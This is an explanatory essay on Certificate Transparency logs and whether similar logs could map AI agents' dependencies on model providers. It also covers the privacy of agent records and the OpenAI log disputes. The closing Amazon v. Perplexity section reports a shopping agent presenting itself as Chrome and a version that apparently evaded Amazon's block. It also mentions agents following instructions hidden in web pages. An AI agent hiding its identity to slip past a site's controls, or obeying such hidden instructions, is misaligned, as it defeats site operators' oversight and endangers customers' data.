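In June 2011, an intruder broke into the network of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the security firm Fox-IT's report on its investigation, dates the first fraudulent certificate to 10 July. DigiNotar detected the breach nine days later and revoked the fraudulent certificates it knew about, but missed one that covered all of Google's addresses ending in google.com. It did not tell the public about the breach.

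An attacker used that certificate to pose as Google and intercept people's traffic. Investigators counted 298,140 affected internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran, though this only roughly indicates how many people were affected. Bits of Freedom's *DigiNotar breach leads to grave security concerns* (2011) reports that the breach became known when someone in Iran tried to log in to Gmail, received a warning and posted about it on a forum. This was seven weeks after the first fraudulent certificate was issued.

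DigiNotar couldn't determine which certificates the intruder had issued because it kept its logs on servers the intruder controlled. Hoogstraaten and colleagues found signs of tampering in the logs. They identified 531 fraudulent certificates but couldn't rule out others. The only safe response was to distrust all of DigiNotar's certificates, and the company went bankrupt (De Tomas Colatin, *DigiNotar (2011)*).

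### How a certificate gets into a log

A team led by Google introduced Certificate Transparency in 2013. If it had existed two years earlier and browsers had enforced it, the intruder would have had to publish the google.com certificate before using it, and Google could have spotted it. The process for a new certificate for the airline usually goes like this:

1. The authority prepares a precertificate, which contains the same details as the final certificate, and submits it to several logs.
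2. Each log checks that the precertificate comes from an authority it accepts. It then returns a signed certificate timestamp, which is a promise to publish the entry, typically within 24 hours.
3. The authority puts these timestamps into the final certificate and gives it to the airline.
4. The log adds the entry to its records and signs a short summary of everything it now contains.
5. When a customer visits the airline's website, the browser checks that the certificate has enough valid timestamps from logs it trusts.
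6. Programs called monitors download the new entries. If one of them finds a certificate for the airline's address, it can alert the airline, which knows whether it ordered one.

The log's summary comes from a Merkle tree, a structure built from hashes. A hash is a short code computed from data, and in practice nobody can find two different pieces of data with the same one. The log computes a hash for each entry, then combines the hashes in pairs until only one is left, called the root. With eight certificates, the tree looks like this:

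```text
                    root
              /              \
          P                      Q
       /     \                /     \
     J         K            L         M
    / \       / \          / \       / \
   A   B     C   D        E   F     G   H
```

A to H are the hashes of the eight certificates. J combines A and B, P combines J and K, and so on. If the log altered the third certificate, C would change, and so would K, P and the root.

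An inclusion proof shows that a certificate is in the log's hash tree. To prove that the third certificate in a tree of eight is there, the log supplies three hashes: D, the hash of the fourth certificate; J, which covers the first two; and Q, which covers the last four. The checker hashes the third certificate to get C, then computes K from C and D, P from J and K, and the root from P and Q. If the result matches the root that the log signed, the certificate is in the log. The checker doesn't have to see the other seven certificates.

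Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof, so the proof for a log with n entries needs at most log₂(n) hashes, rounded up. For a billion entries, that is 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or less than a kilobyte. Searching for the certificate by downloading the whole log would mean downloading about six terabytes, at the average entry size of 5.93 kilobytes that *Certificate Transparency in the Wild* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2019) reports.

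A consistency proof shows that the log has only added entries since an earlier date. Suppose a monitor saved the root, P, when the log had four certificates. The log now supplies Q, and the monitor combines P and Q. If the result matches the new root, the first four certificates are still there, unchanged and in the same order. For a billion entries, a consistency proof needs at most 31 hashes, according to the formula in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling). Browsers still use version 1, but its tree works the same way.

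### Why authorities agreed to it

Browsers made logging practically compulsory for certificate authorities. In January 2015, Chrome began requiring it for "extended validation" certificates, for which authorities check the owner more thoroughly. Chrome and Apple extended the requirement to certificates generally in 2018. Most visitors to a website with an unlogged certificate now see an error, so an authority that didn't log its certificates would soon lose its customers. Chrome's rules for authorities have since become stricter. DigiCert, a large authority, let customers opt out of logging until June 2026, when it had to stop, according to its *Logging public TLS/SSL certificates in to public CT logs*.

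Treitz (2026), in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, reviewed five major browsers and found that none asks for an inclusion proof, which would show that a certificate is in the log. Asking a log for proof about the airline's certificate would tell the log's operator that someone was visiting the airline's website, and would take extra time. Browsers instead accept a log's promise to publish the certificate, which is weaker evidence. They normally require promises from two logs, or from three if the certificate is valid for more than 180 days.

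A dishonest log could sign that promise and never publish the certificate. It could also show one version of its tree to the browser and another to the airline's monitor, and each version would pass its own consistency checks. Chrome partly addresses this by sending Google a random sample of timestamps from users who have agreed to it, and Google checks that the certificates are in the logs. Treitz analysed the protocol mathematically and found that such audits can remove the need to assume that logs are honest, but that having browsers and others compare the roots they have received cannot.

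### What the logs exposed at Symantec

In September 2015, Google learned from the logs that Thawte, an authority owned by the security company Symantec, had issued a precertificate for google.com that Google had never requested. According to SecurityWeek, Symantec said it was for testing and published a report listing 23 such test certificates. But Google found several more using only the logs and "a few minutes of work", according to *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015). Symantec looked again and found another 164 certificates for 76 registered domains and 2,458 for unregistered domains.

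At that time, Chrome didn't require Symantec to log its ordinary certificates, and Sleevi argued that logging them might have revealed the problem earlier. Google therefore required Symantec to log all its new certificates from June 2016.

A second investigation began in January 2017, after someone posted evidence of further questionable certificates on a public mailing list. The initial count was 127, but by March it had reached at least 30,000, issued over several years, according to Google. Most of that increase came from questioning Symantec, which had let at least four outside organisations issue certificates without proper supervision. eWEEK's *Google Threatens to Distrust Symantec SSL/TLS Certificates* reports that Symantec called Google's claims "irresponsible" and exaggerated, and complained that Google had singled it out.

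Although the logs had made the problem with Symantec visible, Google couldn't cut the company off as quickly as browsers had cut off DigiNotar, because too many websites depended on it. Symantec had issued over 30% of valid certificates in early 2015. Google's *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) gave website owners until October 2018 to replace the last Symantec certificates, 21 months after the second investigation began. Symantec agreed to sell its certificate business to DigiCert. Customers of a model provider that turned out to be unsafe would also find it hard to leave quickly.

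### Who reads the logs?

Logs accept any certificate signed by an accepted authority, including fraudulent ones. An attacker who controls an authority can log a fraudulent certificate, get the timestamps and use the certificate immediately. Even if the log is run honestly, the certificate could be in use for up to 48 hours before a monitor can see it, because the log has a day to add the entry and can serve a summary that is a day old. Someone then has to notice the certificate and persuade the authority to revoke it.

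Most website owners can't read the logs themselves. Li and colleagues estimated that doing so properly in 2018 meant downloading almost 30 gigabytes a day. Owners therefore rely on third-party monitors. The researchers tested five of these on 6,000 websites, for which they found about three million certificates. None of the five monitors returned every certificate for all the websites, and for some websites even their combined results were probably incomplete. An attacker's certificate could therefore be in a public log without the victim finding out.

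These figures are eight years old, and individual monitors may have improved. But their task has become harder, because there are far more certificates to read. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) reports that Let's Encrypt, the non-profit authority, now issues more certificates in a day than existed in total in 2013.

### What logs cost and who runs them

Let's Encrypt also runs logs, and Aas puts the annual cloud bill for its original ones at close to a million dollars. Each log stored its entries in a large database, which people could overload by trying to read the whole log. Several important logs from various operators also missed the deadline for publishing new entries, and browsers may stop trusting a log that does this.

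A newer design, the static log, stores the tree as ordinary files of 256 items each, which are cheaper to store and copy than a database. A static log also adds the certificate to the tree before it returns a timestamp, so it can't miss the deadline for adding it. *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight* (McPherrin, 2025) reports that the engineer who led the design runs one for an estimated $10,000 a year, although a busier log may cost more.

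MerkleMap disputes the case for changing to static logs. Its *Static Certificate Transparency* calculates that storing a year of Let's Encrypt's entries in an Amazon database should cost about $27,600, and that the whole system should cost no more than $200,000. This estimate doesn't settle what Let's Encrypt had to pay to serve heavy traffic. MerkleMap runs a monitor and has refused to read static logs, so its users won't see a certificate that an authority records only in those logs. For that reason, Chrome at first required every certificate to be in at least one log of the old design as well. Google's *Discussion* sets out the case for dropping that rule.

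Anyone can read Certificate Transparency's public logs, but a few companies run them and a few browser makers decide which operators qualify. Let's Encrypt now runs only static logs for real certificates, and has preferred static logs for its own certificates since 27 March 2026. Most other authorities still rely on logs run by Google, DigiCert and Sectigo, according to the *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard*. All three companies also issue certificates. Treitz found that each of the main browsers trusts only seven or eight log operators. Chrome's engineers check the logs continuously and expect them to be available 99% of the time, according to *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025).

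The next design, Merkle Tree Certificates, would make separate logging unnecessary. Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) describes how the authority signs the root of a tree that may contain millions of certificates, and the website sends the browser a proof that its certificate is in the tree. A website would have no such proof for a certificate outside the tree. Google and Cloudflare are testing the design, and Google plans to let a first group of log operators issue these certificates to the public in early 2027.

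### Names that the logs reveal

A certificate lists the web addresses it covers, so logging it publishes those addresses. If the airline gets a certificate for refunds-test.airline.example, anyone can learn that the airline has a test system for refunds. An address can also reveal which software a company uses. Laurie and colleagues warn that attackers can use this information to choose and plan attacks. Attackers can watch the logs just as the airline's monitor does, and may find a new system before its owner has finished securing it.

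Some engineers proposed redaction, which would let a log entry show "?.airline.example" in place of the full address. But the airline would then have more trouble telling whether the certificate was one of its own. Version 2 does not include redaction, and Chrome's current rules allow no exceptions to logging.

The airline can still get a wildcard certificate, which covers all addresses of the form *.airline.example without listing each one. For systems that only the airline's staff use, DigiCert recommends private certificates, which don't need logging because public browsers don't have to trust them.

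### SCITT and Agent Name Service

Engineers have begun to apply the same method to other records. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2025) describes a general version called SCITT. A company signs a statement about a product, such as a list of the components in a piece of software. A transparency service adds the statement to a log and returns a receipt, which a customer can check later. The log doesn't have to be public. AUDIT, which Birkholz also co-wrote, would protect agents' records with similar receipts.

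The IETF made SCITT's architecture a proposed standard in June 2026. It has also approved the companion document on how programs submit statements, but that document was still unpublished in late November. IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* also lists 39 related documents, 15 of which mention agents in their titles. One of the 15 only announces that its author has abandoned the proposal, and the working group has adopted none of the others. Two drafts from October 2026 come closest to recording dependencies. One would add claims about the model, software and hardware to a signed record of an agent's action, and the other would connect such records to OpenTelemetry traces.

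Agent Name Service (ANS) already uses a transparency log for agents, and GoDaddy, which sells web addresses, runs a live registry. To register its agent, the airline would first prove that it controls its web address, then receive two certificates, one for the server and one for that version of the agent. The registry activates the agent after adding an entry to the log. According to GoDaddy's *Building trust at internet scale*, each new version, even one with only a minor change, needs a new name, certificate and log entry.

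Other companies can then choose how thoroughly to check the agent. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) defines three levels of checking, Bronze, Silver and Gold, and only Gold includes the log. If the travel agency chooses Bronze, it can deal with the airline's agent without looking at the log.

Anyone can build on GoDaddy's registry. MuleSoft's *Register Agents with GoDaddy ANS* describes how companies can register agents from within MuleSoft's widely sold software for managing connections between programs, but it is unclear how many have done so. The April 2026 draft is an individual submission by employees of GoDaddy, Cisco and others, not an IETF standard, and was due to expire on 15 October.

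An ANS entry would help the agency confirm that it had reached the airline's real agent. It wouldn't reveal the shared model provider, because GoDaddy's name format contains only a version number and a web address. If the airline moved its agent from ModelCo to another provider without changing the version number, the name would stay the same, so the log might not show the switch.

### Could a public log hold an agent's calls?

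Registering an agent is rather like getting a certificate, in that it happens rarely and the company wants others to know about it. But an agent makes calls to its model constantly, and those calls are private.

The number of calls might be manageable. The platform that Zheng and colleagues studied made about 840,000 model requests a day, whereas certificate logs already took in 7.8 million entries a day in the second half of 2018. Waiting for receipts would be a bigger problem. An authority collects its timestamps once, and the website can use the certificate for weeks or months. If a log goes down, the authority may be unable to issue new certificates, but existing websites keep working. If every model call needed a receipt, the same outage would stop every agent that used the log, making the log a more serious shared dependency than many of those it recorded.

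The airline also wouldn't want to publish its agent's calls. It could log only a hash of each day's records, as AUDIT would allow, but nobody could draw a map from the hashes. A hash doesn't hide a short, predictable entry either. If the entry were only a model provider's name, a rival could hash the likely names and see which one matched. To prevent this, the airline would have to add a secret random number to the entry before hashing it.

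As with a trade repository, a public log would make more sense as a record of standing arrangements, which change about as often as certificates do. ModelCo could act as a monitor and object to any entry that falsely named it, just as the airline would object to a certificate it hadn't ordered.

Missing entries are harder to deal with. Browsers reject unlogged certificates, which makes them useless to websites. But the airline loses nothing by keeping its arrangement with ModelCo out of the log, because the arrangement works just as well without an entry.

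### Who could refuse the unlogged?

A public log of agents would become reasonably complete only if someone refused to deal with agents that aren't in it. None of the few candidates is as well suited to that role as browsers are for certificates.

PayCo could refuse payments from agents without a receipt, much as Chan and colleagues suggested tool providers might refuse unidentified agents. But PayCo would lose a fee each time, and a competitor might accept the payment. A browser maker, by contrast, earns nothing from an individual certificate, and the website's owner can get a replacement from another authority. Even so, Chrome took more than three years to move from its first logging requirement to a general one, presumably because users tend to blame the browser when a website stops working.

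The travel agency's agent could insist on the Gold level and refuse to buy from an airline agent that isn't logged. This is closest to what a browser does, because the refusal would come from the customer's side. But the agency wants to sell the ticket, and a passenger who can't buy it there will probably go to the airline's website.

Model providers may be best placed to require logging, since there are only a few large ones. Before activating a business customer's account, ModelCo could require the customer to log that it uses ModelCo's model, and could check the entry against its own records. This would miss agents that run on self-hosted models. It would also miss agents that use ModelCo's model through a cloud company, unless that company had the same requirement. The first provider to impose the rule might lose customers to the others, so the large providers would probably have to act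 together.

Any of these companies could check for a receipt, but the receipt would prove less than a timestamp proves to a browser. The browser has the whole certificate and can check that the log's operator promised to publish that exact certificate. PayCo could confirm that the agency had logged an arrangement with ModelCo, but it couldn't tell whether the agency had left out a second provider.

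## What do agent records reveal about people?

A public log of which companies use ModelCo would contain almost nothing about travellers. The traces and audit records behind it are more personal, because each one concerns a customer's request and may include the customer's reason for making it.

In Flanagan's example, a browsing record may show that someone visited several airlines' websites. An agent's record may show that the same person wanted a flight that suited a medical condition, cost less than a certain amount and got them to a job interview without their employer finding out. Someone with only the browsing record would have to guess at all this, but an agent needs it to choose the right flight. The agent's record can also show which decisions the person was willing to leave to the agent. Flanagan notes that no company involved in the booking necessarily needs all of this information.

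### What metadata shows without the text

A company can leave out the text of the conversation and keep only metadata, such as the time of each call, the service called and the name of the tool. OpenTelemetry's default traces work roughly this way. But metadata can still be revealing if one identifier links a person's activity at different services. Suppose a customer's personal assistant uses the same identifier everywhere:

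| Time | Service | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 09:02 | Airline | search_fares |
| Monday, 09:05 | Kidney clinic in Lisbon | check_appointments |
| Monday, 09:11 | PayCo | take_payment |
| Tuesday, 13:20 | Recruitment agency | book_interview |

Each service has only its own row, but anyone who can combine all four could guess that the customer has a kidney problem and is looking for a new job.

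Removing names from such records gives limited protection. *Unique in the Shopping Mall* (de Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues, 2015) studied three months of credit card records for 1.1 million people. The data contained no names, only a code for each person and the shop, day and price of each purchase. The researchers picked a few purchases at random from one person's record and checked whether anyone else had made the same ones. The shops and days of four purchases were enough to single out 90% of people. Knowing the approximate prices as well raised the risk of being singled out by 22% on average.

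The researchers didn't match the records to names. To do that, someone would need to know a few of a person's purchases from another source, such as receipts or social media. They could then find that person's code and read the rest of their purchases. An assistant that uses the same code across services creates the same problem.

### What AUDIT's shared context gives away

Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge this problem in their AUDIT draft. When a task passes from one company to another, the shared context can reveal three things about it:

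- **Its size:** A company that receives several requests with the same trace ID can tell roughly how large the task is.
- **Its shape:** The parent IDs show which step led to which.
- **Its earlier participants:** The delegation chain lists them by name or pseudonym.

The list of participants can be the most personal part of these records. Suppose a charity for kidney patients offers its members a travel assistant, which passes the Lisbon request to the agency. The airline would see the charity on the list and could guess why the customer was travelling without reading any messages.

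W3C considers the risk of matching trace IDs theoretical, but Kühlewind and Birkholz point out that people already use trace data to profile accounts and that attackers use it to study their targets. Even a transparency log that contains only hashes reveals that an interaction took place and when.

### The ChatGPT logs in The New York Times v. OpenAI

Records can also reach people the customer never expected to see them. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles without permission to build AI models, and other publishers later joined. The publishers wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles, and the evidence was in its users' conversations.

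The court ordered OpenAI on 13 May 2025 to start preserving its output logs, according to Willison in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) explains that this included chats users had deleted, which the company would normally have erased within 30 days. The order also covered business customers who used OpenAI's models through its programming interface, unless they had an agreement that OpenAI would store nothing. If the travel agency's agent had run on one of these models without such an agreement, OpenAI would have had to keep the Lisbon conversation, even though neither the agency nor its customer was involved in the lawsuit.

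OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) still requires the company to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. OpenAI must also keep preserving logs from accounts associated with almost 90 web domains that the publishers identified.

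The publishers also asked for a sample of 120 million conversations and accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million, according to the National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026). In October 2025, OpenAI proposed to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected this in November and ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that the conversations dated from December 2022 to November 2024, so they were older than the preservation order. The sample excluded business customers' conversations.

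In a letter quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI warned that anyone who sued an AI company could now demand tens of millions of conversations. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. He accepted that users had "sincere" privacy interests but considered them sufficiently protected because the sample was small compared with the tens of billions of stored logs, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order limited what the publishers could do with the data. *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* counters that people can often be re-identified in supposedly anonymous data.

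Stein also distinguished the users from people whose phones had been tapped, because the users had "voluntarily submitted their communications" to OpenAI. This reasoning fits agents less well, because the customer chose to talk to the travel agency but may not know that the airline's agent will pass some of the same details to ModelCo.

In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026)). The publishers allege that OpenAI already had anonymised samples of about 10 million and 78 million conversations and had searched them while developing the filter. If so, the publishers want to use data that OpenAI collected to improve its product as evidence against the company.

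The two sides also disagree about how OpenAI anonymised the 20 million conversations. The publishers say about 19 billion automatic redactions made the conversations almost unusable (Darth Sahara, 2026, *OpenAI оказалась под угрозой жёстких санкций из-за сокрытия улик*). According to court filings summarised in Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces Sanctions Fight Over ChatGPT Logs*, the redactions hid the names of news outlets and journalists. In July, the publishers asked the court to penalise OpenAI for withholding and destroying evidence, which OpenAI denies. Software that removes names to protect people could easily remove "ModelCo" from a trace too, making the trace useless for a map.

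OpenAI's expert found 24 cases of verbatim copying in the 20 million conversations, and the publishers' experts found similarly low rates, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. The judges had considered the other conversations relevant too, because they could show whether ChatGPT competes with news sites. In September 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and the publishers all asked Stein to decide central questions without a trial. Stein had not ruled by 2 November, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

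### Minimisation, purpose and storage

Three principles in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bear on agent records. Data minimisation means collecting only the personal data that a purpose requires. Purpose limitation means not reusing the data in ways incompatible with the original purpose. Storage limitation means keeping data in a form that identifies people only for as long as necessary. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, similarly says of ChatGPT's logs that a company that cared about privacy would not keep so much.

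A dependency map can satisfy these principles fairly easily because it doesn't need customer details. The GDPR protects people, not companies, so a record that the airline uses ModelCo isn't normally personal data. A guesthouse that one person owns and runs might be an exception, since a record about the business is also a record about its owner.

The agency would probably calculate its totals from traces it collected for another purpose, such as fixing faults, but the GDPR generally treats statistics as a compatible purpose if there are suitable safeguards. The agency could therefore calculate its totals each month, share them and delete the traces on its usual schedule. An accident investigator would want it to keep the traces longer, which is a good reason to use separate databases for statistics and investigations.

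### Storing only hashes

Kühlewind and Birkholz want future standards to let a company register only a hash of a conversation and keep the text elsewhere. This wouldn't make a map of the agent ecosystem any less complete, because the text isn't needed to draw it.

Hashing an identifier protects much less. If every company hashes the customer's email address in the same way, they all get the same code, which links their records just as well as the address did. Short identifiers are also as easy to guess as short log entries. A booking reference of six letters and digits has 36⁶, or about 2.2 billion, possible values. A computer that calculates a billion hashes a second could try them all in just over two seconds.

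A secret random number would again prevent this. But if the agency and the airline each added their own to the name "ModelCo", they would get different codes, and an analyst couldn't tell that they shared a provider. Companies that want to contribute to a map therefore have to leave the provider's name readable, at least to the analyst.

### A different identifier for each service

The customer's assistant could use different identifiers with the airline, the clinic and PayCo. It could calculate each one from a secret key and the service's name, so the airline could recognize the customer each time but couldn't match its records with the clinic's. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest such identifiers for cases where nobody needs to link the records.

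The protection is incomplete because other details can still match. If the airline records a sale of €143.20 at 09:11:04 and PayCo records a payment of €143.20 a second later, the two records probably belong to the same booking. Rounding the times and amounts would help, but would make the records less useful in a dispute.

Applying the same method to companies would remove indirect dependencies from the map. Suppose the airline appears as "7f3a" in the agency's records and as "c91e" in ModelCo's. An analyst would see that the agency depends on 7f3a and that c91e depends on ModelCo, but not that 7f3a and c91e are the same company, and so would miss the agency's indirect dependence on ModelCo. It would be better to change the identifiers of customers and tasks from service to service but give each company a permanent one, such as its legal entity identifier.

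Without a shared task ID, the analyst would still need the airline's totals for each type of request to estimate how many of its calls to ModelCo served the agency's customers.

### Opaque identifiers at a company's boundary

The agency could also replace the delegation chain with a code before contacting the airline, and keep the key in its own records. The airline would see "agency-8841" instead of the customer's name and the kidney charity. If something went wrong, an investigator could ask the agency whom the code stood for. This would fail if the agency refused, went out of business or had already deleted the key.

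Using codes instead of full chains leaves indirect dependencies off the map, because suppliers can no longer see them. Suppose 30 travel agencies all receive most of their bookings from the same assistant. With full chains, the airline could discover that a failure of that assistant would cut its sales through all 30, whereas with codes it would see 30 apparently separate customers. An analyst could recover the missing links if the assistant's operator or the agencies reported them, since each knows its own direct partners.

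### Tiered access

Another option is to keep detailed records but limit who can read them. The public might see industry totals, while each company could see its own records and an investigator could see the full trace of one disputed booking. OpenAI used a version of this for the 20 million conversations. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* describes controls meant to stop the publishers from copying or printing anything not directly relevant to the case.

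Encryption can enforce some of these limits. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest encrypting the identifier that links a task's records so that only chosen auditors can read it. The encrypted version has to look different each time, or companies could use it as an identifier without decrypting it.

Tiered access preserves the most detail about the agent ecosystem, but only people with permission can see it. The detailed records still exist, so a thief could steal them, and a court or a new law could change who may read them. When a court ordered OpenAI to preserve data, customers with agreements that it would store nothing were safer than those who relied on its promise to delete data later.

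### Published totals with added noise

An exact total can reveal an individual answer. Suppose 500 travel companies use ModelCo, including the guesthouse with a single owner. Someone who knows the total and what all the other companies use could work out the owner's choice by subtraction.

Differential privacy prevents this by adding a random number, called noise, to the total. The publisher chooses a privacy setting, ε (epsilon), where a smaller value gives more protection. For any two sets of records that differ by one deployer, and any range of published results, the method must satisfy:

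```text
P(result with the deployer)    ≤ e^ε · P(result without the deployer)
P(result without the deployer) ≤ e^ε · P(result with the deployer)
```

A standard way to do this for a count is to draw the noise from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical around zero and makes small values the most likely. Its scale is the most that one deployer can change the count, divided by ε. Here one deployer can change the count by at most 1, so the scale is 1/ε. The noise stays within about three times the scale 95% of the time.

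If ε is 0.5, the scale is 2, so the published figure will usually be between 494 and 506. If an observer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the guesthouse uses ModelCo, seeing the published figure can raise that estimate to at most 62% (1.65 / 2.65, since e^0.5 is about 1.65).

| ε | Usual error in the count (95% of the time) | Highest estimate an observer can reach, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
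| 0.1 | Up to 30 | 52% |
| 0.5 | Up to 6 | 62% |
| 1 | Up to 3 | 73% |

A differentially private map would show the large providers accurately but not the rare ones. The noise added for privacy might change a count by six, which hardly matters when the true count is 500 but makes a count of four nearly useless.

Each new publication also reveals a little more. Twelve monthly counts, each with ε at 0.5, add up to an ε of 6, which is very weak protection. To keep the year's total at 0.5, the publisher would have to accept a usual error of up to 72 in each month's count.

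Indirect dependencies are much harder to protect. In the earlier example with five deployers, tool T's record alone raised the number known to depend on M1 from three to five. If a single tool could serve up to 200 deployers, hiding its choice of provider with ε at 0.5 would require noise with a scale of 400. The usual error would be up to 1,200, which would make the count useless in an industry of 1,000 companies. If the tools agreed to disclose their model providers, the noise would have to hide only the deployers' choices, and the usual error would fall back to six.

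### Summaries that leave out the conversations

Some questions require more than a count. An analyst may want to know what people use agents for, which usually means looking at the text. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that lets Anthropic study this without its analysts reading the conversations:

1. Claude writes a short description of each conversation and leaves out private details.
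2. Software groups similar descriptions.
3. Claude gives each group a title and a summary, again without private details.
4. The system discards groups that contain too few people or conversations, and Claude checks the remaining summaries for private information.

The analysts see only the summaries. In a test on artificial conversations whose topics the researchers already knew, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy.

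Anthropic has since used Clio for its Economic Index, a series of reports on the kinds of work people do with Claude. Its 2026 study of agents, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, found that software engineering accounted for nearly half of agents' tool use through the company's programming interface.

Clio relies on Claude to leave out private details and discards small groups of conversations, but neither step mathematically guarantees privacy. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents a similar system that uses differential privacy. The system adds noise when it groups conversations and chooses the keywords from which a language model writes the summaries. This limits how much any one conversation can affect the results, but it also removes some of the detail.

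Both systems describe what people do, so they don't map which companies rely on which. But the airline could use the same approach on its own logs. It could sort its agent's model calls into fare requests, refunds and baggage questions, then report how much of each type goes to ModelCo. Outsiders would get the breakdown by type of request without reading customers' messages. However, discarding small groups might remove the few calls that went to a fallback during an outage.

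## Why would companies refuse to share their records?

A company can remove every customer's name from its agents' records and still not want anyone else to read them.

### Trade secrets

A rival could use the travel agency's records to learn which suppliers the agency uses, how much work it sends to each and, with a price list, roughly what it pays. Even a brief report can do harm if ModelCo learns from it that the agency has no fallback, because ModelCo would then have less reason to offer a discount. A competitor with full traces could also see and copy how the product works, including which model handles which step, in what order the agent calls its tools, and when it asks the customer to approve something.

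Companies may have little legal protection for an agent's design other than keeping it secret. *Privacy-Preserving Methods for Sharing Financial Risk Exposures* (Abbe, Khandani and Lo, 2011) describes a similar problem in finance, where firms rely on secrecy because they have mostly been unable to patent their methods. If a government forced firms to disclose those methods without giving them a patent's temporary monopoly in return, they would have less reason to invent new ones.

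But an analyst can map dependencies without prices, prompts or the order of steps. Broad bands, such as "over half of our bookings", could replace exact volumes. The agency's lack of a fallback is harder to deal with because it is useful information for both the analyst and ModelCo's sales staff. The agency could reasonably insist on reporting it only to someone who neither buys nor sells models.

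### A list of targets

An analyst with a good map could rank suppliers by how many companies would stop working without them, and an attacker would want the same list. The large model providers are already obvious targets, but the map would also expose small suppliers like tool T, which two of the five deployers in the earlier example needed and which might be much easier to break into than a model provider. Attackers already search certificate logs in a similar way to find new systems.

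Secrecy also keeps the same facts from defenders. T may not know how many companies depend on it indirectly, so it may spend too little on security. One compromise is to tell T and its customers about the risk and publish only industry totals. Whoever holds the full map then has to protect it very well.

### Evidence for lawsuits

A company that keeps records may have to hand them to an opponent in a lawsuit, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT conversations. A report on dependencies could be especially awkward. If the agency had reported that it had no fallback, a customer who lost money in an outage could use the report to show that the agency knew about the risk. The agency's lawyers might therefore prefer that nobody examine its dependencies.

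Records can also clear a company. Flanagan gives the example of an agent that books a trip over a customer's budget. If the customer had raised the limit, the agency would want proof. Lawmakers could bar plaintiffs from using reports made for the map, while leaving ordinary logs available to courts.

### Who pays and who benefits

Records cost money to produce, and most of the benefit of sharing them goes to other companies. Suppose ten travel companies could report their suppliers. Each report costs the company that makes it €3,000 a year and improves the map enough to save each of the ten companies €1,000. The table shows how much better or worse off the agency would be than if nobody reported.

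| Other companies that report | The agency reports | The agency doesn't report |
|---|---|---|
| None | −€2,000 | €0 |
| Five | €3,000 | €5,000 |
| All nine | €7,000 | €9,000 |

Whatever the others do, the agency is €2,000 better off not reporting. The other nine companies are in the same position, so nobody reports and all ten miss out on €7,000 each. Economists call this a collective action problem. To solve it, someone has to make staying out cost the agency more than €2,000:

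- **A legal duty:** A €10,000 fine would be enough if the regulator caught more than one in five of the companies that failed to report.
- **A condition of access:** A marketplace could admit only companies that report. This works if a place in the market is worth more than €2,000 a year to the agency.
- **Insurance terms:** An insurer could take more than €2,000 off the premium. It would have its own reason to do so, because a single outage at ModelCo could bring claims from many customers at once.

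Another option is to show the map only to companies that contribute. The agency would then gain by reporting if at least three others also reported, but the first few companies to join would lose money until more joined.

Companies do sometimes pool data voluntarily. Abbe and colleagues point to Markit, a consortium of credit default swap dealers that emerged in 2001. The dealers pooled confidential prices and made anonymised data available to each other and the public. But a dealer can use such prices every day to value its own contracts, whereas a map of dependencies is mainly useful for preparing for a failure.

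AI companies also publish some of their records when they can choose what to leave out. OpenRouter has released figures on the use of each model, and Anthropic on the kinds of work people do with Claude. Neither company named the businesses that depend on it. These reports probably attract some attention from customers.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Some companies don't want to identify their agents because websites can use the identification to block them. Amazon sued Perplexity over Comet, a web browser with an AI agent that can shop for its user. The appeals court's opinion, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (Smith, 2026), places "at the core of the dispute" Perplexity's decision not to send a user-agent string showing that an agent was active. Amazon could have used that string to block the agent.

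Amazon's lawyer gives the company's account in *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025). In August 2025, Amazon noticed Comet's agent presenting itself as Google Chrome. It asked Perplexity to identify the agent, and blocked it when Perplexity refused. Within 24 hours, according to Kaba, Perplexity released a version that got around the block. Perplexity disputes that it knowingly changed the agent's user-agent string to do this. Kaba also told Perplexity to preserve all documents about Comet and Amazon, and Amazon sued a few days later.

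Amazon argued that it has to know which visitors are agents so that it can restrict those that endanger customers' data. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page, and an agent that reads the page may follow them. Amazon also complained that Comet might not choose the best price and that it didn't offer to add items to a customer's existing delivery.

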